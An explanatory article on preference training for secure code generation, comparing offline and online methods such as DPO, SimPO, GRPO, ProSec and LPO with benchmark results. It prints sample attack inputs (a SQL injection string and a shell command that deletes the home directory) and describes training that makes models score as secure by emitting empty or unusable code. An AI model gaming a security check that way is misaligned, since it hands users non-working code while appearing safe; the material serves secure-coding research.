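# Online and offline preference training for secure code generation

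## What is the difference between online and offline training for secure code?

Large language models write a growing share of everyday software, and much of what they write contains security flaws. One remedy is preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that a judge or test rates as better, in this case secure programs, and less likely to produce those rated as worse. In offline training, developers collect a fixed set of programs before training starts. In online training, the model writes new programs as it learns, and an automatic check scores them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a response they sample from the policy during training and score.

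Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. Either of these lines would do the job:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines return the right row for "alice". The first line inserts the visitor's input directly into the query text, so typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. The second line is a parameterised query, so the database receives the query and the name separately and treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

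Security people call the flaw in the first line SQL injection, or CWE-89. The number comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It now covers more than 900 types, according to *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Each entry describes a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a particular product. Research on secure code generation relies heavily on the catalogue. For example, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, count a program as secure if it contains no known exploit pattern from the CWE categories they define.

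A static analyzer searches source code for such patterns without running it. Bandit, an analyzer for Python, flags SQL strings built by concatenation; CodeQL can also trace whether a value from outside the program reaches the query. Both cost less than a human reviewer but miss whatever their rules do not describe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on programs from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

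One preference pair consists of the request, the parameterised query marked as preferred, and the concatenated query marked as rejected. Offline training uses thousands of such pairs.

### How often do current models write the insecure version?

Veracode (2026), a company that sells code scanning, tested 18 models in October 2026 on four weaknesses in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java. It found a flaw in 38% of tasks, down from 44% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, writing secure code on 73% of tasks. Models avoided SQL injection 84% of the time, but they avoided cross-site scripting, where a web page runs text that an attacker supplied, only 18% of the time, and log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a log file, only 13% of the time.

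In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the model completes functions that it could write securely or insecurely, and the company's own static analyzer scans the results. The headline number is therefore wrong wherever the analyzer misses a vulnerability. It also covers only four weaknesses out of hundreds, and the accompanying quality column measures whether the code has valid syntax, not whether it works. The rates by weakness average about 50% rather than 62%, so they probably pool more models than the 18 on the leaderboard.

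Results are much worse on harder tasks with stricter grading. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six coding agents to rewrite it from a specification that never mentions security. It did this at three scales, from a single function to a source tree, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack against the running program. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack on only 25.1%.

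The 25.1% figure does not estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is safe, because the benchmark's developers deliberately chose the hardest public cases in each language, and every task involves code where a human programmer had already made a mistake. Several of the developers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and one Qwen model both helped write the tests and was evaluated on them, though it ranked in the middle. The six agents tested also did not include the two models that scored highest on Veracode's test. Still, a model can do well on Veracode's short completions and badly on this benchmark, so any reported rate of insecure code should specify the tasks used to measure it.

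Asking for secure code in the prompt helps somewhat. When Wu and colleagues appended a one-sentence security reminder to every task on their benchmark, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose by about one point. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a gain of only 1 to 8 points from a similar prompt on repository tasks, in a study that the security company Checkmarx funded. *SecureForge* (2026) found vulnerability rates above 13% in frontier models even when the prompt included the static analyzer's guidelines. The gain for GPT-5.6-Sol is encouraging for preference training in particular, because the model can already write many of the secure programs but doesn't without the reminder. Training is meant to make the secure version the default.

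### The objectives

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the policy with weights $\theta$. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the parameterised query) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the concatenated query).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), minimises

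$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the secure response's fraction grows relative to the insecure one's. A larger constant $\beta>0$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, because a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss. Before the first update both fractions equal 1, the bracket is $\log\sigma(0)$, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$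 on every pair. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while both programs become less likely, provided the insecure one drops faster.

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

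Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the secure response should outscore the insecure one. SimPO has no reference model to stay close to, so $\beta$ only scales the scores. Dividing by length means that SimPO compares average likelihood per token. This is a sensible correction for secure code, because a fix usually adds lines (a check, an exception handler) and every extra token lowers a program's total probability.

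Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no stored pairs. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$, gives each a reward $R_i$, and computes an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. It then maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

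The average runs over prompts and their groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current policy gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability the policy gave it when generating the rollout. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much based on one batch. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

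In a group of four rollouts for the user-lookup request, a program gets reward 1 if it passes the check and 0 if the check flags it. If one rollout uses a parameterised query and three concatenate strings, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the secure program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each insecure one about −0.58. If all four concatenate strings, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (in practice the code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), so the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

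### Why a security score counts as a preference

GRPO belongs in an account of preference training because its advantage ranks each rollout against the others that the same policy wrote for the same prompt. A static analyzer, a test or a reward model (a trained model that scores responses, here for vulnerabilities) scores each program separately, without anyone choosing between two programs. The advantage then keeps only how the scores in the group compare, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

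With two rollouts the connection is almost exact. Say one is secure and the other not, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. At the first update after sampling, when $\rho_{i,t}=1$, and leaving the drift penalty aside, the gradient of the GRPO objective is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Given the same pair, SimPO pushes the weights in exactly this direction, but its steps shrink once the secure program leads by more than the margin. The main difference between the methods is therefore where the pair comes from, not the update rule. However, real systems usually add other terms to the reward, for working code or sensible length. The policy then learns from a ranking of the total rewards, which can place a secure program below an insecure one.

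### Who wrote the code, and does it get refreshed?

The cleanest way to define the difference between online and offline training is to hold the loss fixed and vary only where the responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, training models on chat and summarisation with IPO, a close relative of DPO. Both versions drew prompts from the same fixed dataset. The offline version also took its responses from a fixed dataset, while the online version sampled them from the policy as it changed. The model that ranked the online responses had learned from the same preference pairs, so the online version got no extra human judgements. By this definition, DPO can also be used online. A developer could sample two programs from the current policy, let an analyzer pick the secure one, and apply the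 DPO loss to that pair. Using GRPO and related methods offline is harder, because they assume that the policy wrote the samples recently.

In practice, "offline" and "online" tend to combine two separate distinctions. The first is whether the code used as training data comes from another model or a human, from the starting version of the model being trained, or from the current policy. The second is whether that code is refreshed during training.

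| Setting | Who wrote the responses | When new responses arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, outside code | another model or human programmers | never |
| Offline, self-generated code | the starting version of the model | never |
| Semi-online | the latest policy, at the start of each round | between rounds |
| Online | the current policy | throughout training |

ProSec and DiSCo are offline methods because they train on fixed sets of secure and insecure programs. PurpCode and SecCoderX (Wu, Du and colleagues) are online because they score programs that the policy writes during training.

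People tend to forget the offline row with self-generated data, but it matters most for interpreting the evidence. Suppose a team trains one copy of a model with DPO on pairs written by a stronger model, trains another with GRPO on its own rollouts, and finds that the second writes safer code. The two copies differ in who wrote the training code and whether it was refreshed during training, as well as in the loss and probably the reward. A third copy, trained offline on programs from the starting model, would help separate these effects. If it did nearly as well as the online copy, most of the benefit would come from using the model's own code, and the compute-heavy sampling during training would add little.

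Self-generated data is on-policy only if the current policy sampled it from the same prompt it trains on. Stored programs from the starting model meet this condition only at the first update, because the policy changes after that. Changing the prompt can also make data off-policy. To get a secure answer from the starting model, a developer might add "use parameterised queries" to the request, then delete the hint and store the answer under the original request. The model wrote the whole program, but it might almost never do so from the original request alone. The two programs in a preference pair can also come from different models, as when the policy writes an injectable query, which becomes the rejected program, and a stronger model repairs it to produce the preferred one.

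Online training is a matter of degree. A GRPO run usually takes several updates on one batch of rollouts before it samples the next, so the rollouts are slightly stale by the last update. GRPO uses the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ to correct for this. Training is semi-online when it takes a few thousand updates between batches of rollouts instead of a few.

### Measuring security, functionality and both together

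CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, tests code for security with its Insecure Code Detector, which applies static rules written for tools such as Semgrep and Weggli. *SEEK* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of outputs in which the detector finds no insecure practice. Santos de Moura and colleagues give the detector's recall as 79% against manual labels, so it misses about one insecure program in five. A more serious limitation here is that the detector does not check whether the code works, so a function that does nothing would count as secure.

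CWEval avoids this by running the code. It has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs, and each task has functional tests and a security test that feeds the program an attack. For the user lookup, the functional test would look up "alice" and the security test would try the injection string. The benchmark is narrow because its tasks are standalone functions and each security test checks for one weakness, so a program that passes may have some other flaw.

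Benchmarks of this sort report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. If a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With four programs of which one passes, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is $1-3/6=1/2$. CWEval computes this once for programs that work (func@k) and once for programs that both work and resist the attack (func-sec@k), and averages over tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs per task from each of 28 models, and reused CWEval's own results for four older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a func@1 of 0.94 and a gap of 0.28 between the two measures, which leaves 0.66 for working and secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap among the newest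 flagship models, at 0.13.

A developer who accepts the first answer cares about $k=1$. Results at larger $k$ show whether the model can produce a secure solution at all, which matters for online training because it can only reinforce secure programs that appear among the rollouts.

Separate scores for security and functionality can mislead even when both are accurate. In tests by Yu and colleagues on CWEval, GPT-4o wrote working code on 80.67% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 50.42%. INDICT, a method in which critic models comment on each draft, raised the security score by 21.53 points, but functionality fell by 18.49 points and the share of code that was both working and secure rose by only 5.88 points. Scores can also mislead when readers don't know which programs they cover. Yu and colleagues compute the security score only over programs that compile, so code that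 fails to compile doesn't lower it. Lagonsin gives 24% to 36% as the share of all answers that were working and secure, while Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, the sponsor's page on the same study, gives those figures as a share of the working code.

The effective safety rate (ESR), which Wu, Du and colleagues use as their main yardstick, puts both requirements into one number. It averages the functionality score over tasks and counts that score as zero whenever the code is insecure:

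$$\text{ESR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i\,s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $f_i$ is the functionality score on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is 1 if the code is secure and 0 if not. Take three tasks:

| Task | Functionality $f_i$ | Secure $s_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lookup | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| File upload | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log writer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The ESR is $1.6/3\approx0.53$, whereas multiplying average functionality (0.87) by the security rate (0.67) gives 0.58. The ESR can't be calculated from these averages because it depends on whether the secure programs are also the ones that work. When functionality is all-or-nothing and the model answers each task once, ESR equals func-sec@1.

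If training teaches the model to answer the file-upload request with an empty function, the security rate rises from 0.67 to 1.00, but average functionality drops from 0.87 to 0.53 and the ESR does not change.

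## How do models learn from a fixed set of secure and insecure programs?

Early attempts to teach models secure coding used real vulnerabilities and the commits that fixed them. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched more than 145 million public GitHub commits for such fixes to use in SafeCoder, the training method they describe in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. They kept about 150,000 small commits whose messages contained security keywords, and ran CodeQL on the projects before and after each one. They counted a commit as a fix only if CodeQL's warnings for a weakness disappeared. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 projects and confirmed 1,211 fixes, of which 465 remained after rebalancing and cleaning.

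In one pair, the task is to write a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The vulnerable version makes a 1024-bit key, which is too short to be safe, and the fixed version makes a 2048-bit key. Everything else is identical. SafeCoder applies its security losses only to the tokens that differ, about 9% of a program on average. In the fixed version, an ordinary log-likelihood loss raises the probability of those tokens. In the vulnerable version, an unlikelihood loss adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each of them, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This penalty is close to zero for a token the model would rarely write and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. SafeCoder also mixes the security pairs with tens of thousands of ordinary instruction examples in the same run, so that the model keeps learning to program.

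This is supervised training rather than preference training, because the loss treats the two programs separately and never compares them. On the developers' own test, StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, wrote secure code 92.1% of the time after this training, against 62.9% for a copy trained on the ordinary examples alone. Its pass@1 on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, was 19.4%, against 20.4% for the copy. When He and colleagues applied the losses to every token instead of only those that differed between the two programs, the security rate fell to 79.9%. They used CodeQL both to select the training pairs and to grade the results, and the method brought no consistent gain on weaknesses missing from the training data.

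### Provoking the model's own mistakes

In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) think 145 million commits yielded only 465 pairs because programmers avoid most insecure code before they commit anything, so it never appears in public repositories. Their method, ProSec, gets the mistakes from the target model, the one they intend to train. It also works on a model that has finished its other training, whereas a developer using SafeCoder would have to redo the instruction tuning and any later training.

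The pipeline starts with prompts, because ordinary coding requests rarely give a model the chance to make a security mistake; only about 0.7% of a standard instruction dataset did. For each combination of programming language and weakness, Xu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe situations where the weakness tends to arise, then rewrite an ordinary coding task around one of them. For SQL injection, an exercise about filtering a list of names might become a request for a customer search page backed by a database. They told Haiku not to name the weakness or ask for unsafe code, so the result should read like a normal request. They generated 10,000 tasks per weakness for about $5, then grouped similar ones and kept 2,000, because Haiku tended to repeat itself. The final tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary dataset.

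Next, the target model writes several programs for each task, and a static analyzer scans them. Any program it flags becomes a candidate for the rejected side of a pair.

To get the preferred program in each pair, Xu and colleagues give the same model its flawed program, the original task and the analyzer's findings. They ask it to explain the problem, plan a repair, and write out the complete program without unrelated changes. They sample several repairs and keep those that pass the analyzer. This works because a model can often repair a flaw once it is pointed out, even if it makes the mistake when given only the task. Simple filters then remove code with syntax errors, answers that leave out unchanged parts of the program, and near-duplicates.

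Xu and colleagues decided against the simpler method of pairing each flawed program with another answer to the same task that passed the analyzer. Such an answer can pass by avoiding the dangerous operation. Their example is a Python program that lists the files in a directory. The flawed version inserts the user's input into a shell command, so someone who types `dir; rm -rf $HOME` deletes the home directory. Another answer might run a fixed example command and take no input from the user. The analyzer would not flag this answer, but training on it would not teach a model to handle input safely.

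### Pairs that protect ordinary coding

Security pairs alone can teach a model to use security features everywhere. If a sanitising function appears only in the preferred programs, the model may start adding it to code that just prints text to a terminal, where it can corrupt the output. ProSec therefore includes a second set of pairs, which reuse the fixed programs:

| Pair | Prompt | Preferred program | Rejected program |
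|---|---|---|---|
| Security | the rewritten, risky task | the fix | the flawed program |
| Protective | the ordinary task it came from | the model's ordinary answer | the fix |

The same fix is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so the model has to learn when a precaution is appropriate as well as what it looks like.

Xu and colleagues use a trial run to choose among the many possible protective pairs. They train a copy of the model on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and save it every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, they measure the average per-token log-likelihood of the fix given the risky task, and of the ordinary answer given the ordinary task. If the ordinary answer becomes steadily less likely as the fix becomes more likely, security training is damaging that answer, so a pair that protects it is worth including. They rank candidate pairs by the strength of this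 relationship, keep the top two for each security pair, and drop the weakest fifth of those.

In the final step, Xu and colleagues run SimPO on a shuffled mixture of both sets, about 10,000 pairs in total. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

### Self-generated, but not on-policy

The target model generated every program in the ProSec data, but not always from the prompt used in training. It generated each flawed program $y_l$ from the task $x$ alone, so these programs are on-policy at the first update. It generated each fix $y_w$ from the task, the flawed program and the analyzer's feedback $f$. The fixes therefore came from $\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_l,f)$, whereas SimPO raises their probability given the task alone, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$.

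These two probabilities can be far apart, as in the earlier example where a developer deletes a security hint from the prompt, so training may have to make a rare answer common. The fix still has an advantage over code from elsewhere because it probably keeps the model's own naming, layout and choice of libraries, so training can focus on the security change. Xu and colleagues sampled both programs from the target model for roughly this reason, to disturb its original distribution as little as possible.

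In the protective pairs, the preferred answer is instead the one that is on-policy at the start of training, and the rejected answer is a program the model wrote for a different task.

Because the pairs stay fixed, none of them penalises new mistakes that the policy starts making during training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ProSec has the usual limitations of offline training and suggest online training with analyzer feedback as future work.

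### What ProSec achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on 694 CyberSecEval prompts in C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. They also ran SimPO on SafeCoder's pairs, so the two datasets can be compared using the same model and loss. The coding columns show pass@1 on multilingual versions of two standard benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and training pairs | Vulnerable code | HumanEval-Multi | MXEval |
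|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, none | 50.57 | 32.39 | 40.53 |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder | 44.72 | 28.93 | 41.79 |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec | 33.47 | 34.15 | 44.03 |
| CodeLlama-7B, none | 52.04 | 24.88 | 34.52 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 40.33 | 27.76 | 35.33 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 26.04 | 29.02 | 39.89 |

ProSec halved the share of vulnerable code from CodeLlama and cut it by a third for Phi-3-mini, and average coding scores went up. The reduction varied by language, and Phi-3-mini's vulnerable share fell from 72.17% to 44.27% in C but only from 34.63% to 25.05% in Python. For three other small models, the average reductions were between 7.3 and 12.5 points, but one of them, Phi-4-mini, lost about a point on each coding benchmark.

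These results don't show that self-generated code is better than code from human programmers, because ProSec has several times as many pairs as SafeCoder and its prompts are designed to provoke mistakes. To test the effect of size, Xu and colleagues cut the ProSec data down to the size of SafeCoder's and tested on a random subset of the prompts. The share of vulnerable code was 33.1% with SafeCoder's pairs, 28.9% with the reduced ProSec set and 25.0% with the full set, so size accounts for roughly half of the difference. The rest could come from who wrote the code, the prompts or the analyzer. ProSec checked its pairs with the kind of detector that CyberSecEval uses for grading, while SafeCoder used CodeQL.

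The coding benchmarks also contain different tasks from the security test, so they can't show whether the secure programs work. Wu and colleagues, the developers of SecCoderX, later retested earlier methods and found that these methods often lowered the ESR by 14% to 54%.

Instead of training the model, a developer could have it repair its code whenever the analyzer finds a problem. Xu and colleagues tried this with Phi-3-mini. Allowing up to three repairs left 31.4% of programs vulnerable, five left 26.3% and ten left 19.4%, compared with 25.0% for the ProSec model on its first answer. Training therefore worked about as well as five rounds of repair, without the delay of scanning code on every request. Ten rounds worked better than training, so ProSec had not taught the model everything it could already do with feedback.

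The choice of loss made a large difference. Before training, 40.76% of Phi-3-mini's code on a subset of prompts was vulnerable. Training on the same pairs reduced this to 34.65% with DPO, 25.93% with IPO and 25.39% with SimPO. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings thoroughly only for SimPO, so this is not a fair ranking of the losses. But the nine-point gap between DPO and SimPO is larger than the advantage of ProSec's pairs over SafeCoder's in the size test, so when two published systems use different losses, the loss may account for some of the difference in their results.

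### What happens without the protective pairs

Xu and colleagues kept all the security pairs and varied the share of protective candidates:

| Share of protective pairs used | Vulnerable code (%) | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.92 | 15.28 |
| 30% | 27.54 | 42.13 |
| 70% | 25.58 | 45.12 |

The original model scored 42.8% on coding. Training with a tenth of the protective pairs cut that score by almost two thirds but gave by far the best security result in the study, so choosing by security alone would have selected the worst model. The security result was probably so good because much of the model's output was no longer usable code, and an analyzer finds few flaws in a program that does very little.

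Using somewhere between 10% and 30% of the protective pairs restored most of the coding ability, so the method doesn't need all of them. At 30%, choosing pairs with the trial run left 27.54% of programs vulnerable, compared with 32.78% when pairs were chosen at random, and the coding scores were nearly the same. The protective pairs themselves add no security. When Xu and colleagues added them to SafeCoder's data, the coding score rose from 43.4% to 46.1%, but the share of vulnerable programs also rose, from 33.1% to 34.4%.

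### Taking both programs from a stronger model

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes DiSCo, a dataset of paired insecure and secure programs, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries that are prone to security problems. They combined the two lists to make 10,000 prompts. Each prompt described an issue and asked for a vulnerable program of 20 to 50 lines, a fixed version with minimal changes, a short explanation of each, and a one- or two-sentence task that could lead to either program and did not mention the issue. The dataset contains just under 10,000 pairs and cost about $100.

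GPT-4o's fixes often left the original problem in place or contained another. Hasan and colleagues therefore ran CodeQL and Bandit on the fixes and sent any warnings back to GPT-4o for one round of repair, after which 12.7% still had a flagged issue. Three rounds removed a few more warnings, but GPT-4o began to add unnecessary checks and exception handlers, and a model trained on the result was worse at ordinary coding.

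In one published example, the task is to write a function that fetches data from a URL. The vulnerable version selects TLS 1.0, an obsolete encryption protocol, and turns off certificate checks. It also passes a `context` argument to `requests.get`, which does not accept one, so the program would crash before fetching anything. The secure version restores the certificate checks and adds a timeout, a status check and an exception handler. A model can therefore learn to reject the vulnerable version for reasons unrelated to security.

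In supervised training, the model first learns to write a short security explanation followed by the secure program. The explanation names the weakness and describes both the insecure and the secure approach. Preference training then uses pairs of secure and insecure programs, with the same explanation placed before both programs in each pair.

### Why a few tokens get lost in a whole-program loss

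In DiSCo, the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs in a pair make up 15.6% of the insecure program and 26.1% of the secure one. SimPO averages over all the tokens, and Hasan and colleagues argue that this weakens the signal from the few that matter for security.

Some arithmetic shows how that can happen. Take two versions of the user-lookup function, each 50 tokens long. Suppose that at the point where they diverge, the model gives the concatenated query a probability of 0.9 and the parameterised query 0.1. Training should reverse those odds. With SimPO and $\beta=2$, reversing them widens the gap between the two programs' scores by

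$$\frac{2}{50}\left(\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)\approx0.18$$

The loss falls by the same amount if the odds stay the same but the probability of each of thirty ordinary tokens after the concatenated query drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The loss falls because the insecure program as a whole becomes less likely, but the model still chooses the injectable query nine times out of ten.

Localized preference optimization (LPO), the loss that Hasan and colleagues propose, removes this second route by counting only the tokens that differ. A program compares the two versions token by token and builds a mask for each, $m_w$ for the preferred program and $m_l$ for the rejected one. A mask is 1 where a token appears in only one version and 0 where the versions agree. In the user lookup, everything up to `WHERE name =` gets 0, and the different endings get 1. The explanation also gets 0. If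 $y_w$ and $y_l$ include the explanation, the score gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m_{w,t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m_{l,t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

where $y_{w,<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)+\alpha\sum_t(1-m_{w,t})\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})\right]$$

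The term with $\alpha$ is the regulariser, which applies ordinary supervised training to the tokens that the mask leaves out. It is needed because the masked term does not keep the rest of the program coherent. Hasan and colleagues found that without it, models drifted toward code that did not parse or made no sense. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05.

As written, the formula still divides by the length of the whole response, so masking removes the competing tokens without giving the remaining ones more weight. The extra weight comes from $\beta$, which Hasan and colleagues set to 10 for LPO and 2 for SimPO.

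The mask also marks every difference, whether or not it relates to security. In the URL example, it would cover the timeout and the exception handler as well as the certificate check. LPO then pushes the model toward all three equally.

SafeCoder had already masked its supervised losses, and other researchers have applied the idea to preference training for correct code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) lists one method that concentrates the DPO loss on error-prone stretches of tokens and another, Target-DPO, that restricts preference updates to selected regions of a program.

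### How much LPO helped

SecurityEval is a set of 121 unfinished Python programs, each written to invite a particular weakness. Hasan and colleagues scanned the completions with CodeQL and Bandit and counted a program as insecure if either tool reported any issue at all, not just the one the task was meant to provoke. StarCoder2-7B gave these results, with pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEvalX, a multilingual coding benchmark, in the last column:

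| StarCoder2-7B | Insecure (%) | Coding, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Supervised training on DiSCo | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Then DPO | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| Then SimPO | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Then LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |

Supervised training removed almost half of the insecure output. DPO and SimPO gave no further reduction, but LPO removed nearly two thirds of what was left. SafeCoder's version of the same model reached only 49.8% on this test. LPO also had the lowest insecure share in 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four security benchmarks. The exception was Phi-2 on Asleep at the Keyboard, a set of 29 prompts, where supervised training did better.

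GPT-4o wrote insecure code in 53.2% of SecurityEval completions, even when the prompt asked it to consider security. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4o's programs wrote insecure code far less often. This is possible because GPT-4o was given a description of the flaw when it wrote the preferred programs, much as the target model is in ProSec. GPT-4o was still well ahead at general coding, with a pass@1 of 87.7%.

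These security figures leave out code that the analyzers could not parse, so broken programs do not count against a model. CodeQL and Bandit also supplied the feedback for repairing the training data, so every model trained on DiSCo has an advantage when evaluated with these two tools.

Hasan and colleagues also used different prompts for the security and coding benchmarks. On the security benchmarks, the prompt ended with a heading that leads the trained model to write its security explanation before any code, while on the coding benchmarks it led straight into the program. The 11.4% and the 38.9% therefore come from the same model under different conditions, and neither figure measures how secure its code is when it skips the explanation. This doesn't undermine the comparison between LPO and SimPO, since both trained on the explanations, but part of the drop from 56.3% may come from the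 prompt.

The failure of DPO and SimPO is harder to interpret. Their scores are so close to the supervised model's that the preference stage seems to have changed almost nothing. Dilution could explain this, but so could a learning rate that was too low, since Hasan and colleagues mention that LPO needed a higher one. A whole-program loss can work, since SimPO substantially reduced the share of vulnerable code in ProSec. There, the rejected programs were the target model's own mistakes, and the model had not first had supervised training on secure code. On DiSCo, the model had already learned from the secure programs, and SimPO had to improve it further by steering it away from mistakes that GPT-4o had written on request.

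### Which parts of LPO matter

Hasan and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 with one component missing at a time:

| Version | Insecure (%) | Coding, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| Without the regulariser | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Without the mask (same as SimPO) | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Without the security explanation | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| Without supervised training first | 12.1 | 35.5 |

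Dropping the regulariser gave the most secure model, but it scored lower on coding than the untrained StarCoder2. This run also used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ instead of full LPO's $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=5.4$, so it does not isolate the effect of the regulariser.

The LPO run without the regulariser happens to be a fairly clean test of the mask. SimPO also used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ and had no regulariser, so the main difference between the two runs is the mask, with the learning rate as a possible second one. With the mask, the insecure share fell from 32.0% to 8.0% and pass@1 fell from 38.3% to 27.4%. The mask therefore seems to account for most of LPO's security gain and most of the damage to coding. Adding the regulariser and changing the settings recovers the coding score but raises the insecure share by about three points.

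Without the explanation, security hardly changed but the coding score halved, which is strange because the coding prompts never ask for an explanation. Hasan and colleagues think the explanation keeps the model from over-optimising for security. Alternatively, a model trained with explanations may associate its cautious style with prompts that ask for one, and write normal code otherwise. That would help the coding score but give developers less protection on requests that don't ask for an explanation.

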